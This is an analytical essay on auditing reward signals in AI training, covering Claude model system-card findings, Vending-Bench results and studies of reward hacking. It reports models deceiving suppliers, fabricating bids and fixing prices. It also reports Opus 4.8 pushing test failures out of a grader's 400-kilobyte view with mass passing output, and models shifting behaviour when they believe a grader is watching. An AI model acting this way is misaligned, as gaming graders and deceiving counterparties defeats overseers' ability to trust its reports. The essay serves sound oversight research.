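Anthropic has described a more serious case in much less detail. Some of Claude Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate the model. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains this in a single paragraph of the system card, without saying what the training rewarded, how the company found the link or how large the effect was.

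Scoring an agent on its profit could produce this behaviour. The agent can gain by telling a supplier about a cheaper offer that doesn't exist, and the lie doesn't lower its score unless the grader checks for it. Whether the training for Opus 4.7 rewarded lies in this way isn't public.

The paragraph accompanies results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. Results on other tests in the system card moved in both directions. Several of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page.

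| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench balance at maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Vending-Bench balance at high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Wrong answers about deliberately misleading code | 25% | 0% |
| Malicious computer tasks refused | 89.3% | 81.7% |
| Successful injections, controlling a computer | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful injections, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful injections, web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% |

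(The injection figures are for single attempts on models with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards.)

Opus 4.8 improved most clearly in honesty about its own work. When asked to summarise a coding session that had gone partly wrong, it failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Its improvement in resisting attacks while browsing the web is less certain than it looks, because professional testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts the older model at a disadvantage.

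Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about paying refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It still fixed prices, but less often. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices roughly twice as high. One would expect both failures after removing training on negotiation and on dishonest counterparties.

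Other failures are harder to explain that way. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At maximum effort, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and may have lost track of what it was doing. At high effort, the gap between the two models' balances shrinks from about $7,900 to $2,200. Much of the lost money may therefore have been unrelated to the removed training.

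The honesty gains raise a similar difficulty. Opus 4.8 did better at reporting flawed code than every earlier Claude model Anthropic tested, including models older than Opus 4.7. Some change other than removing something harmful from Opus 4.7's training probably helped, because that alone should have returned honesty only to roughly its previous level, unless the older models had received similar training.

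The deceptive tactics began before Opus 4.7 and did not end with its business training. Andon Labs had seen them in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes their return in Claude Fable 5, released in June. Fable 5 told a supplier about a nonexistent lower quote from a competitor. In separate simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 still earned less than Opus 4.7. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty, but outsiders don't know what business training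 Fable 5 or Opus 5 received.

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article about the launch, concludes that removing the business training made the model more trustworthy. The published evidence doesn't establish this, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are different models and Anthropic reported no ablation of that training. The company may well have stronger evidence internally, since it says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the training contributed to dishonesty, and they don't know how much of the later improvement came from removing it.

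### When a model reasons about its grader

Forecasts based on sampled responses assume that training gradually reinforces what a model already writes. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader can change its behaviour as soon as those beliefs change, even if none of its earlier responses showed the new behaviour.

Anthropic gives an example from its internal use of Opus 4.8. A language model grader checked Opus 4.8's work and told it to keep going whenever there was evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and found that the grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It judged that the grader was wrong about the failures. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of passing test output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. An auditor could have scored thousands of ordinary responses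 without finding this strategy, because it depended on a detail the model had just read in the script.

Such cases were very rare. More generally, in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Early in training it did so even on tasks that never mentioned grading, such as adding a post to a shop's social media schedule. Anthropic did not see clear instances of such overt reasoning in the final model, and found that unwanted behaviour had decreased overall. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of these findings. The review included the objection that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

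Reading the model's reasoning reveals only some of its awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activations detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes. The later system card for Fable 5 reports that this awareness can affect what a model does, though suppressing it mostly changed habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

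A model that recognises tests also weakens the comparison between prompts where a metric applies and prompts where it doesn't, because it may treat both as graded. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. An auditor should therefore use real conversations for the prompts where the metric doesn't apply, if privacy rules allow it.

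### Measuring the influence of beliefs about the grader

To test whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, an experimenter has to change those beliefs and nothing else. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable because models can distrust the prompt, so Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to give their two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

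One set of documents would not be enough to identify the cause of a behaviour. If the documents describe a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like them too, or the documents may just have brought them to mind. Comparing two copies of the model, each with a rival authority that wants the opposite of what the grader wants, separates these explanations. The rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because the model had little reason to care about it.

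For a feature $f$, such as using list comprehensions, the grader gap is

$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the rival wants } f$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the rival has a negative gap. A model with a general preference for comprehensions might use them in 90% of programs in both copies, which gives a gap of zero.

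This gap, measured on three neutral features of coding style, grew over the o3 run, and the growth was specific to the grader. When Højmark and colleagues set other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat. They needed this control because a later checkpoint might simply have been better at absorbing documents of any kind.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the reverse. These beliefs had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late one's. The late checkpoint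 might therefore score well on an ordinary honesty test just because it believed the grader was rewarding honesty.

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 is, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. The trained version's average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

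In a second check, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic, one towards the user, one towards the grader and one towards OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The results were less clear on the three other coding tests, where the copy trained to please users showed little or no preference for the user over the grader. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, which may have masked the effect of the training. An auditor should compare a model's gap with that of an earlier checkpoint, because a gap of 33 points is hard to interpret on its own.

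The main published criticisms of the study are that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and that a supposed company policy on loops or quotation marks gives a model little reason to side with its developer. The honesty tests partly answer the second criticism, since a developer might plausibly insist on honesty. On the first, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b still favoured the grader after safety training. But nobody has published the same measurement on o3 after safety training, so the size of the effect in a finished product is unknown.

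The other criticism is that the study looks only at behaviour. It doesn't identify which training tasks taught the model to attend to graders, or whether the idea came from pretraining and reinforcement learning only strengthened it. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to fix the problem, because the study shows that the model's sensitivity is growing but not which reward signal is responsible. Critics have suggested filtering the training data and suppressing particular internal features to find the cause.

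The accompanying paper provides evidence that watching the model's stated reasoning is not enough. Two checkpoints from the o3 line took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42% of transcripts, but reasoned openly about one in only 30–32%.

A developer could add the belief test to a trial by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint, and would record a prediction that the grader gap will stay flat. If the gap grows, forecasts based on old samples and a repaired metric both deserve less trust. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a reward-following model believes about the reward, without changing its tendency to follow it.

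### Biases a model had only read about

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. They gave the model text about 52 fictional reward-model biases and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other 5, along with new biases that the researchers introduced only in testing.

These behaviours were connected only by what the model had learned about reward models, which supposedly scored them highly. Measuring reward gaps for all 47 trained behaviours would have given no basis for predicting the rest without knowing what text the model had been trained on. The same could apply to real biases, because researchers describe them in papers that may end up in training data. However, Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dozens of exploits that shared one explanation. An ordinary pipeline teaches a much less consistent lesson,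 so the experiment is evidence that such generalisation is possible, but not of how common it is.

The experiment also provided a way to trace a behaviour without retraining. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text finds other recipes, which don't explain the choice. Anthropic instead used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active while the model wrote the recipe. Some were for food and cooking, and others were for reward-model biases. The training text that most strongly activated the bias features described those biases.

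Anthropic then turned the bias features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The published accounts of the goblins and of Opus 4.7 include no experiment of this kind. Such an experiment identifies what inside the finished model produces the behaviour and can lead an auditor to suspicious training data. But an auditor would still need another training run to find out whether the model would have behaved differently without that data, or without a particular reward.

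## Why the audit is hard in a large development pipeline

One extra training run can show whether a particular signal caused a particular behaviour. But a large developer has many signals and many behaviours to check before a release date, and the number of checks grows much faster than the number of signals.

### Thousands of comparisons

Suppose a developer uses 30 signals and wants to check 200 behaviours, which makes 6,000 reward gaps to measure. Collecting the data is manageable, because every signal can score the same responses. For 16 responses to each of 400 prompts, the developer would need 192,000 scores and 1.28 million labels, and a language model could supply most of the labels.

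Chance is a bigger problem, because at the usual 5% significance level, 6,000 tests produce about 300 false alarms even if no signal favours any of the behaviours. These false alarms tend to come in clusters because the tests share responses. If the long answers in a sample happen to be unusually good, every behaviour that is more common in long answers will look rewarded.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. A gap then counts only if it is at least about 4.5 standard errors from zero, instead of 2. For the invented assistant's approval signal, where averaging over 400 prompts gave a standard error of about 0.02, the smallest gap that counts rises from 0.04 to 0.09, so the auditor misses some real incentives. It is usually better to treat the first round as a screen and repeat the flagged tests on new prompts. If nothing is wrong, about 15 of the 300 false alarms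 will pass a second test at the 5% level, and about half of those will show a gap in the opposite direction from the first test.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance, because with enough responses almost every behaviour has a gap that differs from zero. The auditor should rank the findings by how much each behaviour would change in training, and then by how much harm the change would do.

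### Changes that interact

Twenty changes to a training recipe can be combined in more than a million ways, including 190 pairs. No developer can test them all, and testing each change alone, as OpenAI did before combining changes for GPT-4o, reveals little about how the changes interact.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a fix for numerical precision to a baseline recipe raised the success rate that training was approaching from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the same fix from the final recipe, which included several other improvements, made little difference, but the fix helped again on a larger model. A developer who had tested it only by removing it from the final recipe on the smaller model would have called it redundant.

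Some apparent interactions between changes come from measuring in percentages. Suppose flattery appears in 2% of responses, and each of two changes multiplies its odds by five. Each change alone raises flattery to 9%. Adding the two increases predicts 17% for both changes together, but the true figure is 34%. Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this error, though some interactions remain. Under GRPO, for instance, adding a signal alters the influence of the others.

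Removing signals one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can understate each signal's effect. If flattery starts at a rate of 10% and each of two signals multiplies its odds by 100, the rate reaches 92% with one signal and 99.9% with both. Deleting either signal would then lower the rate by only about 8 percentage points, although deleting both would return it to 10%.

Statisticians partly solve this problem with screening designs, which test many changes at once. For 20 changes, 24 training runs are enough. Each change is present in 12 of them. For any two changes, six runs include both, six include only the first, six include only the second, and six include neither. The estimated effect of a change is the average result of the 12 runs with it minus the average result of the 12 runs without it. Because every run contributes to every estimate, the 24 runs give the same precision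 as about 180 runs that test each change separately. Developers haven't reported using such designs on reward signals.

A design this small can't identify which pairs of changes interact. If two changes raise flattery by 10 points, but only together, the estimated effect of each is about 5 points, which at least draws attention to both. But if one change raises flattery when the other is absent and lowers it by the same amount when the other is present, both can appear to have no effect. Interactions also distort the estimates for unrelated changes. Repeating the runs with every change switched from on to off, or off to on, removes that distortion and brings the total to 48 runs. Estimating every pair separately would take at least 211.

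Staged merging fits more easily into the way developers work. The developer adds the 20 changes in, say, five batches of four and tests the model after each batch. If a behaviour becomes more common after a batch, the developer can usually find the responsible change with two more runs by halving the batch twice. Interactions with earlier changes also show up, because each batch is added to everything merged so far.

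When a developer merges changes in stages, an interaction between changes looks like the effect of whichever came last, and slow drift can go unnoticed. A test with 650 responses per model can detect a rise in agreement from 8% to 13%, but not from 8% to 9%, so ten merges could each add one percentage point and all pass. To catch this drift, the developer should compare every stage with the original model as well as with the previous stage.

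### Rare behaviours

A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses will appear about 20 times in 20,000 rollouts. The standard error of its average reward is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.22\,\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For the approval signal that is 0.13 points, which is larger than many of the gaps an auditor wants to find. To detect a gap of 0.1 points reliably, the auditor would need about 280 examples, and so about 280,000 rollouts.

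An audit should not ignore all rare behaviors, because training can make some of them common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with visible example tests. Among the responses that passed only those examples, programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions, but the programs that listed outputs eventually dominated training.

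The rollouts an auditor needs may already exist. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup produced 768 rollouts per training step, so a run would yield 280,000 in about 370 steps. Because the model changes during those steps, the auditor should compare responses from the same stage of training.

Finding the examples is harder than collecting the rollouts. A labeller that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses would flag about 2,800 of them along with the 280 real cases, and someone would have to separate the two. Staged examples take much less work to produce, but the auditor then has to estimate how common the behaviour is.

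### What it costs to confirm a cause

Khatri and colleagues removed the components of their recipe one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Removing each of 30 signals this way would take 480,000 GPU-hours, nearly five times the 100,000 used by their largest run. Doing each run three times to allow for randomness would bring the total to 1.44 million.

Shorter runs save money but can lead to the wrong conclusion. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better on a small budget did worse on a large one. They could predict success rates in the second half of a stable run from the first half, but success rates rise smoothly. The same approach may not predict unwanted behaviour, which can appear suddenly.

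In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while reward hacking rose to about 65% over the final 60 steps. A trial that ended at step 100 would have looked healthy. Beigi and colleagues also asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and why. Its answers predicted later hacking while the visible rate of hacking was still low.

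Using a smaller model saves even more. Deng and colleagues tried to forecast the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts show reward hacking. Their simulator has no language model and instead stores, for each training prompt, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At every step it samples rollouts from these probabilities, works out which would beat the average for their prompt, and updates the probabilities for all the prompts. It learns from real runs how strongly a rewarded hack on one prompt encourages hacking on others.

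They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter one.

| Basis for the forecast | Error in the typical takeover step | Correlation with the true ranking of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe itself | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The real runs did worse because the step at which hacking takes over varies a lot between repeats, and five repeats are too few to average that out. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders in which to present the prompts. In real training, these orders delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

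These results are impressive for a known loophole, but the simulator needs a detector for the behaviour, training prompts from the same collection, and sample responses from the larger model. Developers can't use it to anticipate a behaviour nobody has labelled. The larger model was also only about seven times the size of the smaller one.

Other evidence suggests that an effect can reverse with model size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies methods that train a model on its own outputs. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none at 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23 points on average. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, hacking became less common as models grew, though 11.9% remained at 32 billion parameters even with an improved reward.

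Research on pretraining gives more reason to trust small experiments, under certain conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow predictable trends if researchers tune them thoroughly. The researchers couldn't see the trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they could extrapolate accurately to models several times larger. A poorly tuned small trial might therefore measure the choice of settings more than the choice of metric. The method is also restricted to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between the quantity it predicts and what the model can do. Changing a reward resembles changing the data more than changing the model, so these findings may not apply to reward changes.

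A developer with a limited budget could test a new signal at two or three model sizes. If the effect has the same direction and a similar strength at each size, a full-size run without the signal is probably unnecessary. If the direction changes and the behaviour could do serious harm, the full-size comparison is worth paying for.

### Many teams and bought-in graders

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows what the signals are. In a large company, one team may own the reward for helpfulness, another the click data and a third the rule for choosing checkpoints. Some graders come from outside the company.

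Developers buy many of their reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings, such as a copy of a shopping website, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the result. Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One interviewee said a model might find a bug fix by looking up future versions of the code. Another said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks.

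Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Even at $2,000 each, a tenth of that spending, $100 million, would buy 50,000 tasks, and each would need a way to grade the result. Interviewees said that recruiting experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worried about contractors using language models to do the work.

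Environment companies can't always help with an audit, because they may not know whether a customer uses an environment to supply rewards, as a benchmark or to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. They also sell some environments to several developers, so one faulty grader could affect competing models.

Auditing every task is impractical, but an auditor can take a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen tasks contain no faulty grader, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the tasks have one. In a collection of 50,000 tasks, nearly 500 could still have faulty graders. Purchase contracts could help by requiring sellers to supply the grading code, its change history and the results of attempts to cheat. A developer could also pay someone to try to score well without doing the task.

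Developers have acknowledged the problem. In its 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic said it had renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Deng and colleagues cite reports, in an August post by the company, that loopholes were appearing faster than developers could filter or fix them. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* repeats anonymous hearsay that Anthropic had also paused purchases from data vendors.

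Schedules make investigation harder. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Delaying one model doesn't necessarily give investigators time to catch up, as the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers expanded other projects, which offset about 85% of the reduction, and other models kept changing.

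If an investigation ends after the next model has started training, a register of the signals that shaped each set of training data limits the damage. The team can still use it to find the affected data and remove it from later stages.

### Research done by AI agents

AI agents now do a large share of the work at leading developers, which affects both the number of changes and the resources for checking them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. A Russian news report on the company's November figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher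 per day.

More experiments mean more changes that a developer might combine. Doubling the changes from 20 to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780, so doubling the auditing labour wouldn't be enough if every pair needed a test.

The labour is useful all the same, but its quality is uneven. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. With figures from the two news reports on it, including TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the results for work that an audit would need are:

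| Work | Success without help | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching a trial |
| Analysis | 58% | Comparing scores and behaviours |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting a trial |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Repairing or replacing a grader |

Agents are thus much better at watching for a problem than at building a sound replacement for the environment that caused it. TechRadar adds that their work can look finished but still need substantial correction. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar pattern in eight scientific software projects, where agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. An audit should therefore have agents do the labelling, repeated measurements and monitoring, while people check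 a sample of the agents' work and decide which findings matter.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

If a language model grades the responses and a related model audits the grader, both may approve the same bad responses. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of bad responses. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of bad responses get approved by both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%.

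Training makes this worse because it pushes the model towards responses that the grader wrongly approves. The auditor also approves 20% of those responses if its mistakes are independent of the grader's, but 60% with the correlation of 0.5. An auditor with respectable overall accuracy could therefore miss most of the bad responses that training produces.

A developer can measure the overlap between the grader's and the auditor's errors by collecting known failures, some of them planted, and counting how many fool both models. It can reduce the overlap by auditing with a different model family, a program or a human expert, or by giving the auditor information the grader lacks, such as the full test results. A different company's model may still miss the same failures, since models often learn from similar text and similar human preferences.

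The audit can also become a metric that people optimise. Suppose a team may not ship a signal whose measured gap for flattery exceeds 0.02, and it tries 20 versions, all with a true gap of 0.05. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest will average about 0.013, and the team will probably ship that version in good faith. Retesting that version on new prompts would reveal the mistake. The auditors should keep those prompts from the team and report to a manager who isn't responsible for the release date.

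AI auditors can respond to such pressure too. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents doing alignment research closed 97% of a performance gap and also found ways to hack the reward. Rewarding an auditing agent for the number of problems it reports would invite trivial reports, and rewarding it for clean results would be worse.

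### What outsiders can see

Developers publish little about their reward signals. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic update and the goblins, and Anthropic's account of its business training, did not define the rewards or give their weights. The description that EU law requires goes to regulators.

Disclosure is increasing in related areas. OpenAI publishes figures on how AI speeds up its research and argues that the law should require other companies to do the same. Anthropic is setting up a process for regularly publishing findings about model behaviour beyond those in its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. Neither effort covers reward definitions.

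Outside reviewers have sometimes seen more than the public has. *SimHack* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the agents in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident. Apollo Research worked on saved versions of o3 in its joint project with OpenAI. These reviews examined what the models did, but an incentive auditor would also need to know how the developer scored the models.

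Developers have good reasons to keep environments and graders secret. Barber and Denain report that developers build some environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A published grader could also end up in training data, where a later model could learn how to exploit it.

A reviewer could still measure a reward gap without the reward's definition by submitting labelled responses to the developer's graders and receiving only the scores. This would protect the code and still show whether, for example, agreement with false claims scores higher. The developer would have to supply enough context for each grader to work properly. The reviewer would have to trust that the list of graders was complete, though access to training logs would help to check this. Developers haven't reported offering such a service.

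### Whether testing the finished model is enough

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably skip the audit and test the finished model before release. Checking 200 behaviours in one finished model takes 200 tests instead of 6,000, with about 10 false alarms instead of 300. The finished model already reflects every interaction between signals. The developer doesn't need to extrapolate from a small model, and outsiders can repeat the tests without seeing trade secrets. Testing also measures the behaviour that affects users, whereas a signal with a worrying reward gap may have no visible effect by the end of training.

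This is a strong case, and no incentive audit can replace those tests. But tests find only what someone has thought to look for. People noticed the goblins while using finished models. OpenAI explained that no falling evaluation score or spike in a training metric had pointed to a particular change. An audit based on a list of behaviours would also have missed them, unless it included an open-ended search.

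A test can also miss misbehaviour by checking for it in the wrong setting. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, an unofficial summary of research by Anthropic, describes models that had learned to hack rewards. After standard safety training, they looked aligned when answering simple chat questions but still misbehaved when working as agents. Beigi and colleagues similarly found that training on the true score suppressed visible hacking, but that the hacking returned quickly when they restored the faulty reward.

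Even a perfect release test doesn't identify the cause of a problem. If the test finds too much flattery, the developer can add an instruction to the system prompt or train against flattery, but the training signal that caused the flattery will still affect the next model.

Testing alone makes sense for a company that adapts someone else's model with a small dataset and can't see the original signals. It is also enough when the behaviour is easy to recognise, mistakes do little harm and the developer can easily go back to an earlier version. Auditing the signals is worth the extra effort when they are based on user approval, when the model's outputs will train its successors, or when the model may behave differently under test. It is also the right response when a model fails a release test and nobody can explain why.

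A developer that can't audit everything could measure each new signal's reward gaps for a dozen harmful behaviours before training. For the invented assistant, that means scoring a few thousand responses, which costs far less than a single training run.
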